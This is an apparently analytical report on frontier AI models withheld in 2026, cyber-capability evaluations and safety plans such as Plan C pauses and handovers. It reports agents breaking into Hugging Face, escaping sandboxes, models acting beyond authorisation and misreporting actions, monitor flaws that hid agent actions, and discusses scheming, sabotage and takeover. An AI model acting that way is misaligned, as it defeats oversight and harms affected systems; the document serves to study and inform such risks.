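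## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: models held back in 2026

Two American companies held back leading models in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. Between July and October, OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled a release, mostly because its models kept taking actions it had not authorised.

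### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but restricted access to security researchers. It claimed that the general-purpose model was so good at cybersecurity research that the software industry needed time to prepare. It said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agreed with the restriction and expected other models to have similar abilities soon.

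The launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic wanted to give defenders of such widely used systems "a head start". The project began with nearly 50 partners, and Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in June, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

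Karnofsky had a different use of a lead in mind. Anthropic kept improving the model, so it wasn't slowing its own research. Holding the model back mostly gave time to other companies' security teams, who had until attackers could get an equally capable model from someone else.

The "thousands" of vulnerabilities the model found are a poor guide to how much safer anyone became, because a discovery protects nobody until someone writes a patch, publishes it and gets users to install it. One example is Brotli, a data-compression tool in much of the web's software. In October OpenAI disclosed a flaw in it that attackers could use to run their own code. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but they hadn't released a new version with the correction, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*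 (2026) reported.

### How long the head start lasted

The best public measure of the head start comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

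The simulation is easier than a real attack on a well-defended company because the model starts inside the network, with no one defending it, and isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against better defences.

On 30 April AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model finished the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts and scored 71.4% on AISI's hardest set of shorter tasks, slightly above Mythos Preview's 68.6%. Willison pointed out the same day that GPT-5.5 was already on general sale. By May AISI's figure for GPT-5.5 had risen to 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview's in April.

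Anthropic's lead appears to have lasted 23 days, but ten attempts are too few to establish that. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could plausibly have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one score and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. That would put Mythos Preview four or five months ahead of GPT-5.5, although the margins of error overlap (3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5).

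Mythos Preview had more than one version, which explains part of the confusion. Epoch AI found that an early version was close to GPT-5.5, while the April version was well ahead of it. A newer version finished AISI's attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. GPT-5.5 had probably caught up with only the early version.

By July the exact size of that gap mattered less, because four closed models on general sale had finished the attack. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the best of them succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. It also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July:

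| Model | When tested | Attempts that finished | Average steps completed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Best American models | By July | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was five months older. On a separate test called ExploitBench, it failed in all 41 cases to complete the most serious kind of exploit, which runs the attacker's own code on the target. The best American models succeeded in an average of 20.

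The Institute for Progress had expected a Chinese model to reach Mythos Preview's level by the end of 2026. The strongest candidate is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August. Baptista and Chen reported that, by Z.ai's own figures, it scored slightly higher than Mythos 5, Anthropic's newer restricted model, on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws (84.5% against 83.8%), but much lower on ExploitBench (54.4% against 78.0%). Nobody had verified these scores. The CyberGym comparison is also weak evidence, since Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was already near the test's ceiling.

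Anthropic's test is stronger evidence. In September it reported that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic had no commercial reason to overstate a competitor's abilities, though a dangerous Chinese model helps its case for tighter chip controls. NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems.

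The forecast came true early for attacks on single flaws, but the evidence is weaker for long attacks across a whole network. Irregular, a security research company, found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. Astra is newer and stronger than Mythos Preview, so the comparison shows how far GLM-5.3 was behind the best American model, but not whether it had matched Mythos Preview, the model from April.

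Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August, between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anyone could then run a model with comparable skill at building some attacks, and Irregular found that it refused none of the offensive tasks. Defenders therefore had four or five months of protection from attackers who use open models. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models trailed in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025, so a developer who holds back a model again should expect about as much protection or less.

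Restricting access to Mythos Preview made it harder to copy by distillation, but a developer that keeps its model private can't stop rivals from training their own on hacking problems. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Lambert and the Zyphra researcher consider this kind of reinforcement learning more important than copied answers.

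Z.ai had also shown some caution, delaying the release by two weeks for more safety testing and warning organisations about vulnerabilities first. Other Chinese developers went further in the autumn. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive abilities of their latest models and that Alibaba had released its new flagship without the weights. In October the Chinese government had proposed to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. If the ban takes effect and holds, the nearest careless developer may be further behind than the nearest Chinese one, and a head start like Glasswing's could last longer. In mid-November Anthropic still hadn't put Mythos Preview on general sale.

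### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's troubles began in July, when it was testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, on hacking problems. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers later discovered that agents had also built their own message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI then slowed, paused or withheld its work several times in about ten weeks:

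| When, in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | Agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Slowed the development of Astra | It couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity |
| Until 28 August | Kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold | Its new rules for training environments weren't ready |
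| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra, with the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers | Astra had reached the Critical level |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| 28 September | Cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't stay reliably within its instructions |

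OpenAI disclosed the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but didn't give its exact dates. OpenAI spent the pause isolating the computers where models run code, cutting risky work off from the internet and extending its monitoring. Automated detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to stronger AI investigators. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to stop the model.

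Astra played no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI slowed its release in August because the company's own tests led it to conclude, on the night of 6 August, that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its Preparedness Framework required it to hold back until it had the right safeguards. Axios wrote in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

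On 1 September OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far. It had given Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, some of the hardest problems from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, along with tempting chances to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving them. Sol tried to break in during 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. These are OpenAI's own tests, and a model that behaves well in a simulation may not do so elsewhere, but the difference between the two models is large.

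The improvement didn't carry over to the next model. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its actions to users, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, more bluntly called the problem deception. The plan to spend a lead on safety budgets a fixed number of months for the work. If good behaviour can be lost with each new model, a company needs some of those months again for every model.

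The September pause was shorter and stricter than the one in the summer. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents succeeded, finding unknown flaws in open-source software, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses from a separate review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

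Most of these delays were for repairs after an accident. In its posts of 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI attributed them to the incident and to Astra's abilities, and didn't mention how far ahead of its rivals it was. Under a plan to spend a lead on safety, a slowdown would start at a threshold set in advance and last as long as the safety research required. The slowdown on Astra came closest to this, because OpenAI had written the Critical threshold into its policy beforehand. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first, so that it could resume before other work. But the pauses ended once engineers had secured the training environments, which took weeks, and nobody claimed to have solved alignment in that time.

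OpenAI's competitors didn't stop when it did. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in July, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a week after OpenAI slowed Astra, while OpenAI's largest run was still on hold. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber testing, most of them by Mythos 5. Over the summer, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had attacked outside websites. In November, Mathur reported that Anthropic had delayed its next model until January.

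### What the delays cost

None of these companies has published an estimate of how much it lost by holding back, and public data are too coarse to make one. Anthropic might have taken first place on Epoch AI's index from OpenAI in April if it had sold Mythos Preview to everyone, but even that is uncertain, because skill at hacking doesn't guarantee a high score on a general index.

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. At the usual pace of progress, they would have set it back about one point on Epoch's index if it had made no progress during them. The uncertainty in a single model's score is much larger than that, so the loss would be undetectable even if every rival had continued at full speed. The long hold on OpenAI's largest run may have set it back more, but OpenAI hasn't said how much that run would have improved its models.

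The delay to Astra's release is also hard to measure because OpenAI never announced a date. It released the model 27 days after the slowdown began. Adding the two weeks of the earlier pause gives a delay of at most about six weeks, and the true figure is smaller if Astra wouldn't have been ready on 7 August anyway. Six weeks could be a serious loss when a typical American lead lasts about nine weeks. When Astra came out, Semafor wrote that OpenAI was trying to "regain the initiative", but that was a journalist's impression, and OpenAI might have been in the same position without the delay.

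The effect on revenue and users is harder still to measure. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. Astra went first to organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, with ChatGPT subscribers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A wait of days probably drove few customers away. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, which might bother customers for longer than the wait. Anthropic earned less from Mythos Preview than it would have from a general release, but it had other models to sell.

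Monitoring may do the most to shrink a company's lead over time. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it checks. With a fixed number of chips, a company that monitored all model activity this way could run about a sixth less of it. If progress depended entirely on that activity, the company would lose two months of progress a year, more than both pauses combined. The real loss must be lower, because much research doesn't need monitoring on this scale. Unlike a pause, though, monitoring continues for as long as the models are dangerous, and it shrinks the company's lead every month unless its rivals do the same.

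### The gap between internal and public models

A company's best internal model is usually better than the best one it sells, because testing a finished model takes time and researchers are training the next one meanwhile. On 1 September, two days before anyone outside could buy the first version of Astra, OpenAI was already doing large training runs for future versions. When it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra four weeks later, its best public model would lag its newest internal one for an indefinite time.

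Outsiders mostly compare public models, so they measure the gap between release dates:

*apparent lead = real lead + (rival's delay before release − leader's delay before release)*

Suppose a company finishes a model four months before its rival finishes an equal one, then holds it back for six months, while the rival releases its own after one. Judged by release dates, the company's lead is 4 + (1 − 6) = −1 month, so the rival appears to be a month ahead even though it is four months behind. If a company has not released its model, as Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview by November, release dates can't be used to measure its lead.

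Caution therefore makes a leader look weaker than it is. This could make a rival less anxious to catch up, which is partly why Karnofsky recommended quiet leadership. But it also makes it harder for governments and competitors to tell whether the leader has months to spare. AISI can test some models before release, which helps, but the two versions of Mythos Preview show that a model's name isn't enough to identify what AISI tested, because a developer can improve a model substantially without announcing a new one.

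The same problem is now appearing in China, where a public model with reduced cyber abilities may be weaker than the one its developer uses internally. Charles Li of the threat-research organisation TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards these abilities as strategic assets. If Chinese companies hold back their best models as American companies do, comparisons of released models could overstate the American lead in cybersecurity, the area where Washington most wants an accurate figure.

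The leader also can't measure its own lead well, because it can't test its rivals' unreleased models. In April Anthropic could see that Mythos Preview was far better than any public model at attacking a network, but not how close GPT-5.5 was. Three weeks later GPT-5.5 was on sale, with similar results on AISI's tests.

The leader may not know exactly how capable its own model is. OpenAI decided that Astra might be at the Critical level only after a few days of new tests in August. Test results also depend on how many tokens the tester allows. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated attack, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced a higher score. Two companies with equally good models could reach different conclusions about who was ahead because one had tested more thoroughly.

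These uncertainties make it easy to argue that a lead is too small to spend. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, writes that several people in Washington told her America should be further ahead before it slows down, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead would be enough. She argues that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, but that people discount this because they fear China has some advantage the tests don't capture. Worrying about hidden models is reasonable, since American companies have several. But no evaluation of public models can rule them out, so anyone who insists on certainty will always have a reason to postpone the pause.

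## Plans A to D and AI 2040: how many months safety plans assume

Unlike the people Qian asked in Washington, researchers who write plans for the arrival of dangerous AI have given figures for the lead, ranging from one month to ten years. The figure depends mostly on who is willing to slow down. A company acting alone has only its lead over the next company, while governments that agree to stop racing have as long as their agreement lasts.

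### Who has to be willing

Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, one of the two organisations that reviewed OpenAI's monitoring. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorted plans by how much political will each needs, from a strong international agreement (Plan A) to almost no effort (Plan E).

Greenblatt also co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* with five others. This July 2026 scenario labels its plans with the same letters. It recommends a Plan A in which America and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, instead of the 2030 arrival the scenario otherwise projects. Thomas Larsen, another of the six, described the aim as spreading development over about a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Greenblatt and Larsen also wrote the scenario's accompanying alignment roadmap, which covers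 Plan C in detail.

| Plan | Who has to be willing to act | Time in the 2025 scheme | Time in the 2026 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, including the American and Chinese ones | About 10 years | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | A buffer gained by sabotaging rival projects |
| C | The leading company | 2–9 months | 1–12 months in the roadmap, "a few months" in the scenario |
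| D | A small safety team inside the company | Little or none | Little or none |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Not included |

What each plan letter stands for changed slightly between versions. In the AI 2040 scenario, the US government sees that AI research is about to be fully automated and presses the leading company to pause. The roadmap assumes a company willing to pause on its own, though Greenblatt and Larsen say their advice would also suit a government that wanted to reduce the risk without losing to China.

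Greenblatt put the chance that AI systems with the wrong goals take over at about 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's tentative guesses, but they show how much he thinks more time would reduce the risk. He still concluded that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, where the leaders and staff of AI companies matter most.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) had already told a story much like Plan C. It has two endings, one in which the companies keep racing and one in which they slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues were trying to predict events and said they weren't recommending either ending. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the slowdown ending as a hard reset at a crucial moment, closer to a desperate last attempt than to a strategy. He considers AI 2040's Plan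 C roughly the same story with a bit more awareness of the danger.

The leads measured in 2026 fall within the range for Plan C. The lead would be four to eight months if the American companies all stopped together, and two or three months if the leader stopped alone.

People in the industry seem to expect the shorter figure. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who was the lead author of AI 2027, asked for a show of hands from about 100 people, about 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). He asked how many months ahead a company would be when it had fully automated its own AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up to develop more safely. The typical answer was that it would be about three months ahead and give up a third of that lead.

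That leaves one month for safety. Employees of these companies are well placed to judge what their own leaders would do, and they expected those leaders to keep twice as much of the lead as they spent on safety. However, a show of hands is a crude poll, and people may follow their neighbours.

### Plan C step by step

Greenblatt and Larsen call their roadmap a very rough draft of research in progress. They assume that a responsible company is in front and that American or foreign rivals would overtake it within 1 to 12 months if it stopped. They also assume that its leaders will make large sacrifices for safety, such as slowing down for several months, but lean towards going ahead and will accept a large risk of disaster to improve their chances of winning.

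The company then goes through four stages:

1. It prepares until AI systems make its research staff about three times as productive, or can do nearly all the work that a fairly senior research engineer did in early 2025. Before this point AI is too weak to pose a major threat by itself, and also too weak to speed up safety research very much.
2. It puts the AI systems to work on safety while treating them as possible enemies. By now they may be capable of scheming, which means behaving well in order to pursue hidden goals later.
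3. It pauses when its AI systems are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, whether or not anyone can trust them to do so. It stops making them more capable in general and tries to make them trustworthy, and better at safety work in particular.
4. It hands over. The AI systems then do virtually all the work of building their successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions.

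During the second stage the company relies on AI control, meaning monitoring and restrictions that should prevent serious damage even if an AI system is trying to cause it. Greenblatt and Larsen worry most that a scheming system would secretly alter the next model so that it shares the schemer's goals. They worry less about sabotage of safety research. Escape onto the internet ranks below both, because the company's data centres hold far more computing power than an escaped AI could easily get elsewhere.

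The company would also use AI labour to gain more time. For example, AI systems could develop ways to check that other countries are keeping an agreement, or produce demonstrations of the danger that persuade governments to act.

Research during the pause is mostly trial and error. Researchers test the monitoring by having an AI try to evade it. Scheming is hard to observe because schemers hide it, so researchers build models that scheme or do something similar and look for treatments that work on them. To find out whether an AI's judgement is sound on questions that nobody can easily check, they might ask it to rediscover unpublished safety results. After each attempt they change the training and try again. A short pause allows fewer attempts, and Greenblatt and Larsen list running out of time for them as one way the plan could fail.

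The company shouldn't spend its whole lead before the handover. Afterwards its AI systems have to build safe successors while staying ahead of less careful competitors, or else find a way to hold them back. The roadmap has four ways this could end well:

- The company finds a cheap alignment method and gives it to everyone.
- It stays ahead of all its rivals for good.
- Governments stop the rivals through regulation.
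- The leader sabotages them.

If alignment remains expensive, giving the method away won't help much, because competitors in a hurry won't use it.

Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect a company to follow this plan. They guess that companies will pass the threshold for pausing too quickly and then hand over to their AI systems without deciding to, as people become too slow to follow what the systems are doing.

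### Why the pause comes late

A month of safety work gets more done when AI systems can do much of it, so it makes sense to save the lead for when they are most useful. Greenblatt sometimes estimates the gain with a simple rule:

*safety research speed-up = (AI research speed-up)^0.6*

The exponent is below 1 because safety research is harder to automate. Its answers are difficult to check, and AI systems tend to be worse at tasks that nobody can score. A scheming system might also do bad work on purpose. However, safety research depends more on labour and less on computing power than capability research does, so extra labour should go further.

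By this rule, AI that makes capability research three times faster makes safety research about 1.9 times faster. When capability research is fifteen times faster, which Greenblatt associates with AI that outperforms the best human programmers, safety research is about 5.1 times faster. A four-month pause would produce about 8 months' worth of ordinary safety work at the earlier point and about 20 months' worth at the later one. Researchers in the later pause would also be studying systems closer to those they plan to trust.

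This argument depends on the company getting safely to the later point. Greenblatt and Larsen think control methods will probably still work on AI that is ready for the handover, but they aren't sure. They would accept somewhat more risk along the way to have more time at the end. They would pause sooner if control methods failed sooner. They would also slow down earlier if the lead was long enough for two slowdowns, or if Chinese progress came mostly from leaked American work, so that an early slowdown would barely shrink the lead.

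In other cases Greenblatt and Larsen would continue past the threshold without handing over, mainly if the AI systems' own ability was limiting the safety research. They doubt this will happen, because they expect the limit to be people's ability to understand the work, and a smarter AI would have to wait for its human supervisors just as often. They would also continue if they had a method they trusted to prevent scheming in stronger models, or if the company did not intend to pause and its safety staff had to work with whatever came next.

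Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human ratings and later headed safety at CAISI, puts more weight on slowing down early. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that AI developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later when it matters. He thinks an AI takeover attempt could succeed as early as next year, and he puts the overall chance of a takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

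Pausing late requires a company to recognise the moment and still be able to stop, and Christiano's case rests on that weakness. Larsen estimates that AI would speed up AI research 5 to 100 times at the threshold, though he calls this pretty uncertain. If progress were 100 times faster, a company that noticed the threshold a week late would have overshot it by almost two years of progress at the old pace. At 5 times faster, it would have overshot by about five weeks, which is much less alarming. OpenAI's tests of Astra in August took several days, and its research was going nowhere near 100 times faster.

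The two positions are partly compatible, since a company could practise stopping now and still save most of its lead for later. But if it follows Christiano's advice alone, every week of practice shortens that lead. It would lose less of its lead if its rivals followed the advice too.

### What a six-month lead buys

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest careless rival, after allowing for copying, when it reaches the threshold. The company stops all capability research during the pause. In the table below, a month of safety work means what its staff could do in a month without AI help.

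| Months in reserve | Months paused | Work done without AI | Work at 3 times the speed | Work at 10 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 40 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 30 |

With a tenfold speed-up, even the most cautious company in the table does two and a half years of safety work in a three-month pause. This is why people who know how short the leads are can still take Plan C seriously.

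Under Greenblatt's rule, a tenfold speed-up in safety research requires AI research as a whole to go about 46 times faster. A threefold speed-up requires AI research to go about six times faster, which is near the bottom of Larsen's range for the threshold.

AI also can't speed up every part of the work. Some experiments take as long as they take, and people have to read and understand the results before they trust them. If *f* is the share of the work that stays at the old pace and *s* is the speed-up on everything else, then:

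*overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)*

If a quarter of the work stays at the old pace, a threefold speed-up on the rest gives an overall speed-up of 2, and a tenfold speed-up gives about 3.1. With two months in reserve, the four-month pause then produces 8 months of work instead of 12, or 12 instead of 40. Infinitely fast AI would produce only 16, because people would need all four months to do their quarter of the work.

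A four-month pause would leave time for only one attempt at any experiment that required training a large new model, if each training run took about three months, as Epoch AI assumes. The company would do better to keep as many tests as possible small and to prepare the large ones before the pause starts.

Fast alignment work by an AI doesn't help people if the AI is working for itself. A reader commenting on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* said, from memory, that one of the AI systems in AI 2027 did about ten simulated years of alignment work in two real months, which is about 60 times normal speed. But that system was working out how to align its successor to itself, so the people in the story would have been better off if it had been slower.

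#### When the rival speeds up too

The table assumes that a rival six months behind will take six months to reach the leader's current level. Epoch AI and CAISI estimated these leads by comparing past models, built when AI did much less of the research. If the rival also has AI systems that speed up its research, it will close the same gap in less time.

If a rival is six months behind and research isn't automated, the leader can do six months of safety work before the rival catches up. If automation makes the rival's research three times faster, the rival closes the same gap in two months. The leader's safety research goes 1.9 times faster by Greenblatt's rule, so the leader gets through about four months of work in that time, even if it keeps none of its lead in reserve. If the rival's research goes ten times faster, the rival catches up in about 18 days, and the leader gets through less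 than two and a half months of work.

This is too pessimistic as a forecast, because a rival that is behind has weaker AI systems and gains less speed from them. It also assumes the rival has enough chips to run them. But it shows that a month of lead is worth more after automation only if the lead still lasts about as many months. An early pause would avoid part of this problem, because the rival would be slower too.

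The value of the reserve also depends on research speed. If the leader resumes with a two-month reserve and its research goes ten times faster, it can do 20 months of ordinary research before the rival reaches the point where the leader paused. If safety precautions cut that speed in half, it can do only ten months' worth. A company that expects its precautions to slow research a lot therefore needs a longer reserve, which leaves less time for the pause.

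### Too little time, and other objections

Greenblatt and Larsen are among the plan's harshest critics. They write that Plan C makes the best use of limited resources but doesn't ensure a high degree of safety. They think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably its most likely outcome. This is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's 2025 estimates, which put the chance of a takeover below 50% even under the much weaker Plan D. He may have become more pessimistic, or they may mean only that a takeover is likelier than any other single outcome.

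The AI 2040 scenario also treats Plan C as better than racing ahead but still a bad plan, for three reasons. A pause of a few months is probably too short. Even if the AI systems become reliably obedient, it matters a great deal whom they obey. The risk of a third world war is also too high.

A longer lead would solve only one of these problems, the lack of time, and would make the other two worse. The further ahead the leading company is, the fewer people control the world's most powerful AI systems, and the more reason its adversaries have to act before it is too late. In Qubit's account of the scenario, success at alignment could leave a handful of people, or even one person, in command of the world's only army of superintelligences. Karnofsky's careful company and Aschenbrenner's long American lead both run into this problem. Doing the safety work well can't solve it, because it arises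 only if that work succeeds.

A one-sided pause also does nothing to slow the other side. The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on AI 2040, argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that if only America slowed down, China would race on. AI 2040 therefore proposes a deal with China, although AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that alignment is extremely difficult, doubts that more time of this kind would help. According to Mowshowitz, Soares thinks people working with AI systems on alignment are likely to settle on wrong answers. He suspects that the right answer is to give up on building superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and that people would rather push on than accept this. He expects even the ten-year version in Plan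 A to fail for this reason. If he is right, the 40 months of work in the table above would mostly produce wrong answers that people are confident in.

Soares still thinks Plan A might work indirectly, by producing evidence that persuades world leaders to shut AI development down altogether, which AI 2040 calls Plan S. AI 2040 is sympathetic to Plan S but doesn't recommend it. It argues that Plan S would be hard to win support for and that the agreement would be unstable over time, so people need to keep moving forward and see some benefit.

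Soares and the roadmap differ on whether people can tell a good alignment result from a bad one. Greenblatt and Larsen hope to find out by testing, at least once they have ruled out scheming. Soares's objection is strongest for the conceptual work, which the roadmap describes as the hardest to check. Some ways out of the problem would take years in any case. Greenblatt guesses, with very low confidence, that copying human minds into computers would take three to five years of enormous effort even with help from powerful AI, and he considers it almost hopeless under Plan C.

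Other critics reject the handover itself. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has warned about its risks and wants the government to require reports on how much of their research companies have automated. Boaz Barak of OpenAI believes people should keep control, using trusted AI systems to monitor the others and hold back any that could endanger the world. Mowshowitz replies in *Being Against Handoverism* that this would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and that Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz knows of no less dangerous alternative to a handover, except not building superintelligence.

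Mowshowitz's reply is persuasive about the endpoint, but Apollo's proposal would be useful under any of these plans. If a government knew how much research each company had automated, it could better judge when the threshold was close, and the companies could check their guesses about one another.

Defenders of Plan C mostly compare it with Plan D, in which perhaps ten people inside each company try to reduce the risk while everyone else races. They mostly don't claim that Plan C is safe. Even Greenblatt, who helped write AI 2040, says its Plan A isn't likely to happen. A company already close to the threshold without an international agreement has to choose between spending some of its lead on safety and spending none.

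If, during the pause, researchers caught an AI system trying to plant hidden goals in its successor, the company would have evidence that might win support for an international slowdown. Greenblatt and Larsen would want it to keep records good enough to convince suspicious competitors and foreign governments that the incident wasn't staged. But they think it quite possible that governments would remain unconvinced or fail to coordinate. In that case the company might keep catching its AI systems misbehaving but have to use them anyway.

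### Letting a rival overtake

When its lead runs out, the company could also stay paused and let competitors pass it, which Greenblatt and Larsen call "self immolation". It would put all its resources into alignment and preparing for a safe handover, then give the results to whoever ends up carrying out the handover. Without a reserve to protect, it could take as long as it liked. Because the company would be giving up so much, the move would also be a credible signal to governments and competitors that it was seriously worried.

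OpenAI's Charter once made a similar promise, to help a careful project that was ahead of OpenAI. Here the leader would instead step aside for whichever project came next, which might not be careful.

The obvious objection is that a careless rival probably wouldn't use the safety methods it was given. Greenblatt and Larsen accept that this may be true, but they point out that it is also a convenient belief for a leading company. They think chief executives would almost certainly refuse to be overtaken, yet they consider it quite plausible that stepping aside will look obviously right in hindsight.

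Scott Alexander has argued against making this the main demand. He coined the term SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness") for the view that companies, their employees and countries should all stop regardless of what others do. He agrees that a global pause would be best, but thinks it probably won't happen, and that many of the futures that turn out well depend on a careful company carrying out something like Plan C. He argues that if the careful companies stop and the careful employees leave, nobody will be able to do that. Mowshowitz summarises and disputes this argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

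Mowshowitz thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue. He also thinks the practical differences between the two sides are smaller than they look.

The strength of the reason depends on how much Plan C reduces the danger and how likely stopping is to bring about an agreement. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 45% under Plan D. Suppose the risk under Plan C is 30%, a figure invented for this example, and that stopping leads either to Plan A or to a race among the remaining companies under Plan D. Stopping is then safer only if it has at least about a 39% chance of leading to Plan A. One company's departure is very unlikely to have that much influence over Washington and Beijing.

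But if Plan C carries a 40% risk, stopping needs only a 13% chance. That is still high for a company that simply withdraws, though less far-fetched for one that has just caught its own AI systems in a serious sabotage attempt and can prove it. Greenblatt and Larsen put Plan C's risk nearer to 40% than to 30%, which is a reason to take stopping more seriously than they expect any company to.

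## Proposals of 2026 to lengthen the American lead over China

A company that follows Plan C can use only the lead it holds when its AI systems become dangerous, probably a few months. In 2026 Anthropic, a Washington think tank and others proposed first lengthening America's lead over China. They focused on the national lead because a government can restrict chip sales and, in principle, order every company in the country to slow down. Aschenbrenner had wanted a long American lead for similar reasons in 2024, but the newer proposals quantify it and name the policies that would produce it.

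### Anthropic's case for a lead of one to two years

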